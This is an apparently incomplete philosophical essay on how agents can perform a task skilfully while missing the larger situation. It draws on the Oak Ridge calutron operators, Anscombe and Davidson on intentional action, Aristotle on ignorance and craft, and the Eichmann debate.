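# Skilled performance of a part without a grasp of the whole: what it shows about agency

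## What is it to do a task well and miss the situation?

An agent can do a task expertly while being ignorant of the larger situation, mistaken about it, or unmoved by it. Philosophers of action encounter this when they ask what skill is and what it takes to act knowingly. Neurologists see it in some of their patients, and accident investigators see it in experienced crews. More recently, it has appeared in AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to pursue a task over many steps. What it implies about agency depends on what the agent is missing. A wartime factory in Tennessee is a simple first case.

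### The contest at Oak Ridge

The factory, code-named Y-12, separated uranium for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium; nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Y-12 separated the two with machines called calutrons, which Theodore Rockwell, an engineer on the project, described in an oral history reprinted in Y-12's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"*. A calutron heated uranium salts to a vapour, gave the atoms an electric charge and sent them round a half-circle in a magnetic field. The heavier atoms followed a slightly wider path and landed in a different receiver. But the atoms scattered, the separation was very incomplete, and somebody had to sit at each control panel and keep adjusting the knobs to get the most out of the machine.

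At Berkeley, where the physicist Ernest Lawrence had invented the calutron, the operators had always held a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering, according to Y-12's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*. Oak Ridge had far too many machines to staff that way (1,152, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Calutron Girls*), so Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran the plant, hired young women instead, many of them just out of high school. It taught them the job but kept its purpose secret. One operator, Gladys Owens, remembered sixty years later that a man in authority had told her class at the end of training, "I can't tell you what you are going to be doing". He said he could tell them only how to do it, and that God would have to help them if the enemy got it first.

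Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, described the contest in a 1965 interview (*General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Lawrence came to Oak Ridge with about twenty people from his laboratory. They ran each new unit until they had worked out how to operate it, then handed it over to Tennessee Eastman's trainees. After several handovers, Nichols told Lawrence that the young women's units were producing more than the ones Lawrence's PhDs were running. Lawrence thought he was crazy, but they checked and Nichols was right. Lawrence then said his people were not trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and they lost again.

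This story comes from the man who won the argument, who told it twenty years later and gave no production figures. Nichols believed that the operators had on average less than an eighth-grade education, which is hard to reconcile with all the accounts that describe them as high-school graduates. Moore, in *The Calutron Girls*, a post for the National Archives, says that Lawrence himself declared the contest and that his scientists were at Berkeley, as does the Tennessee Encyclopedia, whereas Nichols had them working at Oak Ridge. The comparison may also have been unfair. If Lawrence's team always took the newest units, with their faults still in them, and the operators took over units that already ran properly, the physicists started at a disadvantage. Rockwell's separate recollection gives the story some support. He recalled that the women did extraordinarily well, and that when a PhD stepped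 in to improve the tuning he usually made it worse. It seems safe to say that the operators were at least as good at the job as people who understood the machine, but nobody can now tell from these accounts how much better they were.

Nichols attributed the result to obedience. When the needle drifted to the right, an operator turned the knob by the amount her instructions gave and went back to her knitting. A physicist turned the knob too, but then wondered why the needle had moved and started fiddling. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) quotes Nichols as saying that the women had been "trained like soldiers". Rockwell thought instead that the operators had a feel for the machine, like a country boy who knows no engineering but can tune an old Model T with his fingertips. Lantero (2018), in *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"*, combines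 the two explanations, saying that the operators called a supervisor when something went wrong, while the scientists tried to diagnose the fault, and that the operators also had a better touch on the dials.

On Nichols's account, the operators need not have been skilled at all. They might have been following a procedure that anyone could follow, with the advantage that they left it alone. The best evidence against this is the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Gladys Evans' Interview*, recorded in 2005, in which Evans, an operator, described watching four to six gauges and inching each needle up "just a hair at a time". Higher readings were better until the machine cut out, and then she had to work all the gauges back up. An operator who had slept badly could hold the needles at a modest level all night and nobody would bother her. Evans preferred to get as much from the machine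 as she could, which meant finding the point just before it cut out and holding the needles there. When she overshot, she could usually recover within five minutes. She describes doing much more than following instructions, though this is one woman's memory of her own work, and other operators may well have done less.

Knowing about the bomb did not make the physicists perform worse under any of these explanations. If Nichols was right, they were distracted by curiosity about the machine. The operators lacked two kinds of knowledge, of how a calutron works and of what the plant was for, and only the first could explain the contest. Knowing the purpose may even help in other work. Shortform's *Richard Feynman, The Manhattan Project, and a New World*, a book summary, relays Feynman's account of the computing staff he ran at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. After he got permission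 to tell them what their calculations were for, their output rose tenfold and they found ways to run several problems at once. The tenfold figure is second-hand and somewhat doubtful. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits Feynman with cutting each calculation from three months to under three weeks, but does not attribute the gain to the disclosure. Still, the contrast makes sense because Feynman's staff could rearrange their own work, unlike the operators at Y-12.

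The managers at Y-12 had arranged the operators' work so that the hidden facts would make no difference to it. As the uranium going into the machines became richer, the correct meter readings would otherwise have changed. George Banic, who worked on the calutrons for years, recalled that technicians fitted shunts to the meters so that operators could keep aiming for the same numbers whatever the purity of the feed. An operator could therefore be excellent at the job while knowing nothing about the material, because someone else had already accounted for it.

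### Parts and wholes

A *sub-task* is a bounded piece of activity that has its own standard of success and is part of something larger the agent is doing or contributing to, such as keeping the needles as high as they will go. The *encompassing situation* is the set of facts outside the sub-task that determine whether doing it is worthwhile, permitted or safe, or whether it is what the agent takes it to be. For Evans's shift, this includes the fact that Y-12 was making material for a bomb, but not the colour of her uniform. *Skill* is a practised capacity to succeed at a kind of task across varying conditions, unlike a fixed routine, which runs the same way whatever happens. *Agency*, in the plainest sense, is the capacity to act. Evans acts when she turns a knob, unlike the needle when it swings, because she is pursuing a goal in light of how she takes things to be. Philosophers disagree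 about how much more agency requires.

Grasping a situation means having the relevant facts, seeing how they bear on what one is doing, and being able to let them change what one does. Facts alone are not enough. Towards the end of the war, Evans's supervisors let her climb up to a small window and look at what she was making. She saw a ray something like a rainbow and could not imagine how it could be producing anything. When the newspaper announced the atomic bomb, she did not know what an atomic bomb was. Another operator, Ruth Huddleston, saw how the news bore on her own work when she heard it. The Tennessee Encyclopedia quotes her as saying, "I kept thinking I had a part in killing those people". She weighed this against the fact that war involves killing, came to accept it, and went on thinking about it. The announcement changed her understanding of what she had been doing at the panel,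 but not her skill at it.

The operators' superiors did not grasp "the whole" either, because each task is part of something larger, which is itself part of something larger again. Turning a knob raised a needle, which raised the yield of uranium-235, which brought a bomb nearer, which was supposed to shorten the war, and nobody in 1944 knew what the bomb would do to the world afterwards. Nichols recalled that the carpenters at Oak Ridge built from the plans without knowing what a building was for. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, knew what the plants were for but did not need to understand how they worked. When an interviewer asked Nichols whether such men had the necessary grasp of the physics, he answered, "Why do they need to?" Nichols himself signed contracts for almost two years without finding out what legal authority he had to sign them. When the DuPont company asked to see that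 authority in 1944, the War Department had to write the delegation and backdate it to 1942. Whether his work was permitted was clearly part of the larger situation, and Nichols, who ran the district, had assumed that it was.

Everyone misses part of the whole all the time, so that alone can't count as a failure. It is more useful to ask whether the agent is acting without regard to some fact outside the task that ought to change whether or how they do it. Even an agent who fails in this way may not be to blame. The operators had signed up to help win a war, and some of them said that those who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs.

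### Four ways to miss the situation

Suppose a restaurant cook makes a perfect peanut sauce and sends it to a guest with a peanut allergy. Someone watching the kitchen would see good cooking and a terrible mistake, but could not tell which of at least four things had gone wrong.

The cook may *lack the information*. Nobody told him about the allergy, and nothing in the kitchen would have revealed it.

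The cook may have the facts and fail to put them together. At noon the manager mentioned that a regular guest, Mrs Hall, cannot eat peanuts. At eight a waiter says the order is for Mrs Hall. The cook remembers both remarks, but it never occurs to him that one bears on the other.

He may have put them together and still *fail to act on what he understands*. He knows that this plate must go out without the sauce, and would say so at once if asked. But while cooking he adds the sauce out of habit, as he does every other night.

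Or he may *misread the facts because his task biases him*. "No peanuts" is written clearly on the order slip, but he is absorbed in getting the sauce exactly right and it is nearly ready, so he takes the note to be about the dessert. If someone asks whether the plate is safe, he says yes and explains that the note is about the dessert.

We can separate these cases by asking what would have prevented the mistake. A cook who lacks the information needs somebody to tell him. The cook who carried on automatically already knows, so he needs something that stops the plate, such as a second person at the counter. A cook who has not connected two remarks may need only the question "who is this for?" The cook who misread the slip is harder to help, because he has an answer ready, and it came from the same absorption that makes his sauce good. Like the cook with the two remarks, he has failed to see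 how a fact bears on what he is doing, but in his case the sub-task itself distorted his reading. Real cases will often be mixtures, and the categories are worth keeping mainly because the remedies differ.

The calutron operators lacked the information because the army deliberately withheld it and sometimes replaced it with a falsehood. Nichols recalled a cover story, presented as a secret to make it convincing, about a gasoline catalyst that would extend the range of bombers. When Evans looked through the window, she had never heard of the facts she needed to make sense of the ray, so she had not failed to put them together. There is also no sign that the work distorted how the operators saw things. Once the army told them the truth, they began to understand the situation.

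Colonel Nicholson, the British officer in David Lean's film *The Bridge on the River Kwai* (1957), is a prisoner of the Japanese army, which wants his men to build a railway bridge. He finds them demoralised and working badly, and takes charge to restore their discipline and self-respect. He has the site moved to better ground, reorganises the labour, and gives his captors a much better bridge than they could have built themselves. Telling him the truth would not have helped, because he already knows that he is helping to build a railway that will carry enemy troops and supplies. When his medical officer suggests that the work could be seen as collaboration, Nicholson's answer, about morale and what British soldiers can achieve even in captivity, is not a stupid one. He asks "What have I done?" only in the last minutes of the film, after he has helped to expose the Allied commandos who have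 come to blow up the bridge.

By then, Nicholson has learned nothing new about what the bridge is for. He seems more like the cook with the slip than like someone who had never put the facts together. The bridge has become the thing he is good at, and he takes every fact about it as a fact about the quality of the work. The operators would have needed more information to see their situation, but Nicholson had the information he needed from the start, and being an excellent officer and organiser did not help him see what it meant.

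Skill seems to consist in responding well to situations. If being skilled partly means seeing what is going on, it is odd that someone can do a task well and still miss the situation. Some philosophers' accounts of skill seem to rule such cases out.

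## What is an agent doing when it knows only part of what it is doing?

Someone who doesn't understand the whole situation is still doing something. When a calutron operator turned a knob, she was raising a needle and also helping to make a bomb, but she knew only that she was raising the needle. In the 1950s Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, worked out how to describe such cases, and much of the later philosophy of action builds on her account or disputes it.

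### One action under several descriptions

A man sawing a plank may be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise with the saw. Anscombe (1957) pointed out in *Intention* that he may know he is doing one of these things without knowing that he is doing another. All three are true descriptions of a single action. *Anscombe's Intention*, a student guide from God and the Good Life, explains that sawing Smith's plank is not something the man does in addition to sawing the plank in front of him.

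Anscombe used the question "Why are you doing that?", in the sense that asks for a reason, to identify the descriptions under which an action is intentional. If someone answers "I wasn't aware that I was", the question does not apply, and he is not doing that thing intentionally. A man who saws a plank without knowing that it is Smith's has a reason for sawing the plank but none for sawing Smith's plank. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his father unintentionally.

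Her best-known case has more steps. A man is moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is working the pump to fill the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water, and he is filling the cistern to poison the people in the house. He knows that somebody has put poison in the source, and he hopes that these people's deaths will make the world better. Each time we ask why he is doing something, the answer gives something wider that he is doing, for the sake of which he does the narrower thing. Many other descriptions are true of him, such as that he is wearing out the soles of his shoes. But he is not pumping in order to wear out his shoes, so that description does not belong in the series.

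Anscombe counted one action here, with four descriptions. The American philosopher Donald Davidson agreed, and argued for this view in a 1971 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He imagines a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, and the poison kills him. So her killing the king cannot be a further act, and is that same movement described by its effect. Davidson thought that only the description of an action can expand to include its consequences, whereas other philosophers, including Joel Feinberg, had written as if the action itself could.

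Now suppose the man at the pump does not know about the poison. His arm moves in the same way, the cistern fills just as fast and the same people die. He can still explain why he is moving his arm and why he is working the pump. If we ask why he is filling the cistern, he will say that the household needs water. But if we ask why he is poisoning people, he will not know what we are talking about. He does poison them, since his single action has that effect, but he does not do it intentionally.

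Another difference, easier to overlook, is that he thinks he is supplying the house with drinking water but isn't, because nobody can safely drink it. So because of his ignorance, he is doing something he did not intend and is not carrying out an intention he has. His intentions still match what he is doing as far as moving his arm, working the pump and filling the cistern, and differ only after that.

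Anscombe used the term *practical knowledge* for the knowledge an agent has, without observation, of what he is intentionally doing. The man at the pump has to look to find out how full the cistern is, but he knows without looking that he is trying to fill it. Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the list made by a detective following him. If the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective has written down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. The innocent pumper's belief about the water is like the detective's list, and it is mistaken because it doesn't fit the facts. His practical knowledge of the pumping is sound. He lacks an ordinary fact about the water, which he would have had to learn from someone else or by testing it.

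Anscombe also discussed a man who knows about the poison but pumps anyway, because pumping is his job and he wants his wages. By her criteria he is not poisoning the household intentionally, since the poisoning is no part of his reason for pumping, but she added that this would not absolve him of murder. Kieran Setiya's *Intention* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes much the same man and concludes that he poisons the people intentionally although he does not intend to. The disagreement seems to be largely about how broadly the word "intentionally" applies. On either view, he differs from the innocent pumper, who would stop if warned, because he already knows about the poison and keeps pumping.

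### How much the agent has to know

Davidson turned Anscombe's idea into a test of agency. He proposed that an event is someone's action if that person does it intentionally under some description. Suppose I tip my cup on purpose, believing that it holds tea, and spill my coffee. I do not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still my action, because I meant to empty the cup. If the coffee spills because you jog my arm, spilling it is not my action. In another of his examples, a naval officer presses a button to call a steward for a cup of tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the battleship *Bismarck*. The officer has sunk the *Bismarck*, because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent.

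The officer has misunderstood almost everything that matters about his situation, but by this test he is still an agent, and even the agent of the sinking. Many mistakes also count as actions by this test, for a similar reason. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose, but as Davidson pointed out, someone who misreads a sign is reading it and trying to get it right.

Davidson thought that an agent must know what he is doing under some description, but not under every description under which his action is intentional. His example was a man who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. The man does not know, or even feel confident, that he is succeeding. But if all ten copies are coming out, Davidson argued, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally. In a companion example, a man writes a will to provide for his children and is unsure until he dies whether it will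 work.

For a long time philosophers took these examples to have refuted Anscombe, who held that people know what they are intentionally doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a reply that grew out of Michael Thompson's work on actions in progress. Someone can be crossing the street even if a car hits her before she reaches the other side, so she can know that she is crossing without knowing that she will get across. Similarly, if the copier can check his sheets and replace any that are illegible, he can know all along that he is making ten copies. If he has only one attempt, as in a copying competition, he doesn't know that he is making ten, but then ten legible copies would be too much a matter of luck for us to say that he made them intentionally.

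Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, defends Anscombe differently. He notices that Davidson's examples work only for certain activities. It is hard to imagine someone intentionally cutting a strawberry in half while unsure whether she is cutting it, but much easier to imagine a blindfolded runner winning a race without knowing it. On his account, the runner is winning only if she will have won, and he calls activities like this achievements. If making ten copies is an achievement, the copier can know he is doing it only if he knows he will succeed. Stathopoulos suggests that perhaps nobody performs an achievement intentionally. The runner intentionally runs the race as hard as she can, and may win as a result. Alternatively, people who achieve something intentionally may know beforehand that they will succeed. The first suggestion seems to give up a lot, since we would normally say that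 a runner who trained for years to win a race, and won it, did so intentionally.

John Schwenkler gives a harder case for Anscombe, in which a man fills one of several cisterns in order to poison a household. The man knows that some of the cisterns are broken but not which, and his happens to be sound. He is in full control, so he is not just lucky, as the one-shot copier would be. He is filling the cistern intentionally, it seems, yet he can honestly say only that he thinks he is filling it. Setiya's own proposals ask for less than Anscombe did, and would count the man's action as intentional. In some of his work, Setiya requires only that an agent believe he is doing what he intentionally does. In other work, he requires the agent to know which basic actions he is performing, meaning actions such as moving his arms, which he does not perform by doing something else. The belief version still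 has trouble with Davidson's copier, who does not believe that he is succeeding.

Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, argues against the standard interpretation that Davidson rejected Anscombe's view.

We do not have to settle this to say what the innocent pumper is doing. The copier and the man with the cisterns are unsure whether they are succeeding at what they are trying to do. The innocent pumper is not trying to poison anyone and has never thought of it. As Schwenkler observes, "I didn't realise I was doing that" usually expresses a complete lack of awareness rather than mere uncertainty. Anscombe, Davidson and Setiya could all agree that someone so unaware is not intentionally poisoning the household, though he is intentionally working the pump.

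### Where the mistake enters

The pumper's question-and-answer series shows how one thing he does serves another, but not how he keeps a long project going. Michael Bratman's work on planning helps explain that. Bratman argued that intentions for the future fit inside larger plans, which people fill in as they go. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who plans a trip to Daytona Beach has to book a hotel and decide how long to stay. If he wants snacks for a car race, he has to decide which snacks to get, then where to buy them, then how to reach the shop. Deciding on Daytona Beach also means treating the destination as settled. If he reconsidered it every morning, booking the hotel would be pointless.

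People with limited time and attention need this sort of stability, and Bratman thought it rational for them not to reconsider many of their plans. A man who tested the water before every stroke of the pump would never fill the cistern, so he settles the matter once and gets on with the work. But after that he will reconsider only if something catches his attention, so he will keep pumping if the water contains a poison with no colour or smell.

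The pumper probably never considered the poison, even when he was making the plan. Davidson noted that when I intend to eat something sweet, I assume that it is not poisonous. I do not intend to eat it *provided that it isn't poisonous*, because I could never list all the circumstances in which I would not eat it. My intention depends on a view of the situation that is not part of what I intend. The pumper's plan likewise assumes that the water is fit to drink. He could check that each step of his plan serves the next and still not find the mistake.

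The French philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie divides intentions into three levels, in work from the 2000s that draws on the psychology of movement. A *distal* intention sets a goal and a rough plan for reaching it, often well in advance. A *proximal* intention fits that plan to the agent's present time and place. A *motor* intention governs details of the movement that the agent is mostly unaware of, such as how hard to grip and when to push. For the pumper, the intention to keep the household in water is distal, the intention to start on this handle now is proximal, and the intention that governs the force of each stroke is motor.

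At each level he relies on different information to tell whether things are going well. He guides his stroke by the feel of the handle, and he can see from the rising water that the pumping is working. Poison changes neither, so although he would feel a jammed handle at once and adjust his grip or stop to look at the pump, he has no comparable sign that the water is deadly. His mistake is in the assumptions behind the distal intention, and his actions at the lower levels can succeed perfectly whether or not those assumptions are true.

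An agent can fail even when his distal intention is correct. In Davidson's example, another officer aims a torpedo at what he takes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. If he was right to want the *Tirpitz* sunk and aimed well, he went wrong at the proximal level, when he matched his plan to the ship in front of him. Setiya's entry on intention gives a more everyday case, in which a man means to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turning. There may be nothing wrong with his goal or his walking. The cook who adds peanut sauce out of habit, when he knows that this plate must go out without it, fails in another way. His distal intention is correct and he has the right plate in front of him, but his intention does not control his hands.

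A person can also understand the whole situation and not act at all. Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber realises that he could save himself by letting go, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. He understands his danger and wants to be rid of the other man's weight, but he does not let go intentionally. Myrto Mylopoulos and Pacherie trace cases of this kind to a failure at the level of motor intentions. The climber is almost the reverse of the innocent pumper, who acts competently without understanding what his action will lead to.

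Some philosophers doubt that there are sharp divisions between the stages of an action. Thompson treats deciding to make an omelette, buying the milk and breaking the eggs as phases of one activity, and thinks the line between intending and doing is largely arbitrary. He may be right. To explain the pumper's mistake, we need only the more modest claim that the signs of a good stroke differ from the signs of a project worth carrying out, and that an agent can follow the first set of signs while missing the second.

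### Ignorance as an excuse

If the innocent pumper did poison the household, we still have to decide whether to blame him. Aristotle took up this question in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He held that a person acts voluntarily only if he knows the particular circumstances of the act: what he is doing, to whom or what, with what instrument, for what end and in what manner. In one of his examples, which is close to Anscombe's pump, a man tries to save someone's life by giving him a drink, and the drink kills him.

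Aristotle distinguished acting *through* ignorance from acting *in* ignorance. The innocent pumper acts through ignorance, because his not knowing about the poison explains why he poisons people. If he were instead too drunk to notice a warning on the well, he would be just as ignorant of the poison, but Aristotle would say that he acts in ignorance, because of the drink. Aristotle approved of laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, since the offender could have stayed sober, and of punishing people for not knowing what they could easily have found out. Similarly, God and the Good Life suggests asking whether a person knew, or should have known, that a given description was true of what he was doing.

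Aristotle held that an act done in ignorance is involuntary only if the agent later regrets it. Suppose two innocent pumpers learn the truth the next day, and one is horrified while the other shrugs. On Aristotle's view, the first acted involuntarily, and the second acted neither voluntarily nor involuntarily. It seems strange that a man's later feelings could affect whether his earlier act was involuntary. One way to make sense of this is to treat the regret as evidence. It suggests that the horrified man would have stopped if he had known, so his ignorance made a difference to what he did, whereas the other man might have gone on pumping.

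The absorbed cook, who takes "no peanuts" to be about the dessert, is harder to place. He is mistaken about a particular circumstance, and the mistake explains why he sends out the sauce, which sounds like acting through ignorance. But he made the mistake because he was absorbed in his cooking, much as the drunk man missed the notice because of the wine. Concentrating on a sauce is not a vice, and it is part of what the restaurant pays him for. Still, he could have read the slip twice. He seems to deserve some blame, though less than the drunk man, and Aristotle's two categories do not say how much. (Sleepwalkers, who may not know what they are doing under any description, raise a separate problem.)

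Aristotle refused to excuse a person who knows all the particulars but does not know what he ought to do. He regarded that ignorance as part of a bad character. His view bears on a famous claim that a capable man failed to understand what he was doing.

### Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann ran the office in Berlin that organised the deportation of Jews from much of Europe to ghettos and killing sites. Israel tried him in Jerusalem in 1961 and hanged him in 1962. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial for *The New Yorker* and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963. She described a man who was good at organising and negotiating, cared a great deal about promotion, and talked in stock phrases. She thought he was not stupid but thoughtless, meaning above all that he could not look at anything from another person's point of view. In that sense, she wrote, he never realised what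 he was doing.

Arendt cannot have meant that Eichmann lacked the facts. He testified that he had been sent to watch Jews being killed, and he knew where the trains were going. He was ignorant of nothing important on Aristotle's list. Nor could he have answered Anscombe's question by saying he was unaware of sending people to their deaths. Arendt's Eichmann resembles the man who knows about the poison and pumps for his wages. He fails to see why the deaths should matter to him, and Aristotle would not accept that kind of ignorance as an excuse. Arendt did not accept it either, and she agreed with the death sentence.

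But Arendt's portrait may be wrong. Bettina Stangneth, a German philosopher and historian, studied Eichmann's papers from his years of hiding in Argentina, and the recordings and transcripts of his 1957 conversations in Buenos Aires with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Arendt had seen only a small part of this material. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), Stangneth describes a committed Nazi who was proud of his work. He told Sassen's circle that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed more than ten million Jews, and he regretted that they had not. Stangneth argues that he played the dull official at his trial to save his life.

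Eichmann had an audience in Buenos Aires too, one he had reason to impress, so his boasts there are not straightforward evidence either. His conduct during the war is better evidence. In July 1944, after Hungary's regent had halted the deportations, Eichmann arranged for another train to take Jews from the Kistarcsa camp to Auschwitz. An official who was only doing his job could have accepted the halt. An ambitious official might have sent the train to please his superiors, but together with what Eichmann said in Argentina, this act fits Stangneth's account better than Arendt's. A defender of Arendt could answer that a fanatic who repeats slogans is not thinking either. That answer might save her general idea about thoughtlessness, but it makes it hard to maintain that Eichmann did not realise what he was doing.

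If Stangneth is right, the killing belongs in the series of answers to "Why?". Eichmann arranged the trains to destroy the Jews, just as Anscombe's first pumper fills the cistern to poison the household. He would then not be an example of someone who did his part well and missed the whole. He claimed to be one because he was on trial, which is a reason to be careful when anyone claims to have known only their own part of the work.

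The innocent pumper is the better example. He does not know about the poison, so he does not intend to poison anyone, but he is still the agent of the pumping, which he understands. Much the same would be true if he did not know that the pump was connected to a cistern, or even that it was a pump, and was just moving a handle up and down because somebody asked him to. Davidson thought that a person who acts intentionally always knows, under some description, how he is moving his body, even if that description is only "in just the way required to tie my shoelaces". On Davidson's test, a person can be ignorant of nearly everything his action amounts to and still be acting.

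## Does skill itself require reading the situation?

Davidson's test counts the man at the pump as an agent. But almost anyone can work a pump, so his case does not tell us whether a highly skilled person could be equally wrong about what she is doing. A simple argument suggests that she could not:

1. Skill is a capacity to respond flexibly to circumstances.
2. Someone who misses the situation is failing to respond to circumstances.
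3. So nobody can miss the situation while exercising a skill.

If skill itself requires reading the situation, then Gladys Evans was either less skilled at her control panel than she seemed or understood more than she seemed to.

### Which circumstances?

Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2021), in *Skilled Action Control*, report a broad consensus that skilled people adapt what they do to their goals and to the details of the context, even when the context is unusual. They have to adapt because circumstances never repeat exactly. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) started much of the modern debate, pointed out that a fielder who has practised catching cannot have practised catching this particular ball, at this speed and height.

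In *Skill*, Carlotta Pavese (2026) thinks skilled people are flexible in two ways. They can adjust their movements as they go to reach a fixed goal, an ability she calls guidance. They can also stop or change what they are doing when their goal changes. Psychologists test for this second kind of flexibility by training people to press different buttons for two snack foods, then making one food less appealing. People who then press the button for that food less are acting on what they currently want, while those who keep pressing it as before are acting from habit, in the psychologists' sense. Pavese would not count a habitual capacity of that kind as a skill.

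The cook who adds peanut sauce out of habit fails this test. He may pour neatly and stop at the right amount, but his pouring isn't guided by his present goal of sending out a safe plate. Pavese allows that an action can be skilled overall while some parts of it are merely habitual, so the cook may still be cooking skilfully, even though he isn't exercising skill when he pours the sauce. The argument therefore has some force against an agent who fails to act on what he understands, but none against a cook whom nobody told about the allergy. That cook would stop as soon as he heard, and everything he does fits his goals, even though those goals don't fit the facts.

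The argument fails to distinguish between two kinds of "circumstances". Skilled people respond to the circumstances that affect whether they succeed at the task, such as a needle that starts to drop or a machine that is about to cut out. Evans missed the circumstances that determined whether the task was worth doing, such as the bomb, but she could still respond superbly to the needles.

Existing definitions of skill and control support this reply. Joshua Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, holds that an agent has control when her behaviour repeatedly and flexibly matches her plans, whether or not the plans are any good. Pavese requires that someone with an ability succeed in most of the situations *in which she tries*, counting only situations at least as normal as her present one. This doesn't require that she was wise to try. Pavese thinks there may be more to an ability than this,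 but her further conditions for a skill, such as having learned it actively and being able to improve it, don't require it either. And since Pavese requires success only in *most* situations, a skilled person can have lapses. Even if reading the whole situation were part of a skill, the argument would show only that a skilled person can't regularly fail to read it.

This reply needs an independent way to decide what a task includes. Otherwise, we could excuse any expert's mistake by defining her task so narrowly that the mistake falls outside it. If a surgeon operated flawlessly on the wrong knee, for example, we could say that choosing the knee was never part of surgery. Shepherd describes skills as belonging to *action domains*, clusters of actions such as basketball or knee surgery that have their own goals, standards of success and familiar circumstances. Before anyone makes a mistake,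 we can learn those standards from what people train for and what other practitioners expect of them. Surgeons expect one another to check that they have the correct knee, so this surgeon's mistake was a failure of skill. Nobody expected a calutron operator to know what the uranium was for, and the army deliberately kept that from her.

A task can depend on a larger whole without the person doing it having to understand that whole. An attorney's work, for example, makes sense only in relation to judges, clerks and a body of law. Gallagher and Varga (2020), in *Meshed Architecture of Performance as a Model of Situated Cognition*, take from the philosopher Marc Slors the term *task dependency* for the degree to which a task makes sense only as part of a larger set of coordinated tasks. Slors adds that people in such a system need not think about the other roles in it. Turning knobs at Y-12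 made sense only as part of separating uranium, but the operators could do it well without knowing that.

Some skills include much more reading of the situation than others. Christensen and Bicknell (2022), in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, compare high jumping with competition bouldering. High jumpers face the same set-up every time, and one technique has dominated since the late 1960s. Boulderers get four minutes to inspect a wall they have never seen, and may find a route that the wall's designers did not anticipate. A boulderer who can't read a wall is a poor boulderer, however strong her fingers are, but even one who reads it perfectly may fail to notice that she is too ill to compete.

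### Craft and wisdom in Aristotle

Aristotle drew a related distinction between craft and practical wisdom. The *Metaphysics* begins by comparing experience with craft, or *technē*. A person with experience knows that a certain remedy helped Callias and Socrates when they had a certain disease. A person with craft judges that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that disease. Aristotle thought that experienced people often do better than people who have only the theory, because a doctor has to cure Callias and not mankind in general. The result of the contest at Oak Ridge is consistent with his view.

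Even so, Aristotle ranked the master craftsman above the manual worker, because the master knows the causes of what they are doing. Manual workers, he wrote, "act without knowing what they do, as fire burns", except that fire burns by nature and they work from habit. The comparison is unfair to someone like Evans, who was trying to find the point just before her machine cut out. It also fits badly with his own remark, just before, that experienced people succeed with individual patients. Patients all differ, so these people must be doing more than repeating themselves.

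Pavese sees Aristotle's *technē* as an ancestor of her own notion of skill, and thinks that the manual worker's experience is more like a habit. That reading does not commit Aristotle to the argument that a skilled person cannot miss the situation. He thought that nobody has a craft without knowing the reasons for what he does, but the reasons he had in mind explain why a remedy works or why a wall stays up. A doctor can know exactly why a drug cures fever without knowing that his patient is a murderer who will kill again.

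Aristotle also thought that crafts form a hierarchy. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he placed bridle-making under riding, and riding under military strategy. The rider decides what a good bridle has to do, and the general decides where to ride. A bridle-maker can therefore be a master, with a full understanding of leather and horses' mouths, and leave the purpose of the campaign to someone else. Aristotle considered knowledge of the purpose of each action the most authoritative kind, but he did not require every craftsman to have it.

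Aristotle assigned the question of how to live and act well to practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which he defined in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* as a true, reasoned capacity to act with regard to human goods. He argued that it is not a craft because we judge deliberate mistakes in the two differently. A gymnast who falls on purpose, to show her pupils what not to do, is better than one who cannot help falling. But doing wrong on purpose counts against a person's wisdom more than an honest mistake does. A person can withhold or misuse a craft and still have it, which is not true of practical wisdom.

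Aristotle put *cleverness* between the two. It is the ability to find and take the steps that achieve one's goal, and it is admirable if the goal is good and villainous if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal, and Aristotle thought that pleasure and pain could stop a person from seeing what he ought to aim for. Arendt's Eichmann, a capable organiser who could not see why the deaths should matter, would be clever but not wise. So Aristotle's answer to the argument is that reading the whole situation takes a virtue, and people can be very good at their work without that virtue.

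### Knowing how

Ryle rejected the common assumption that a person acts intelligently by first consulting a rule or fact and then applying it. He called this assumption the intellectualist legend. As Mylopoulos (2023) explains in *Skilled Action and Metacognitive Control*, Ryle objected that applying a rule correctly itself requires know-how. If knowing how always required consulting a rule, a person would need another rule to apply the first, and so on without end. Someone can also know many facts about cycling and be unable to ride a bicycle.

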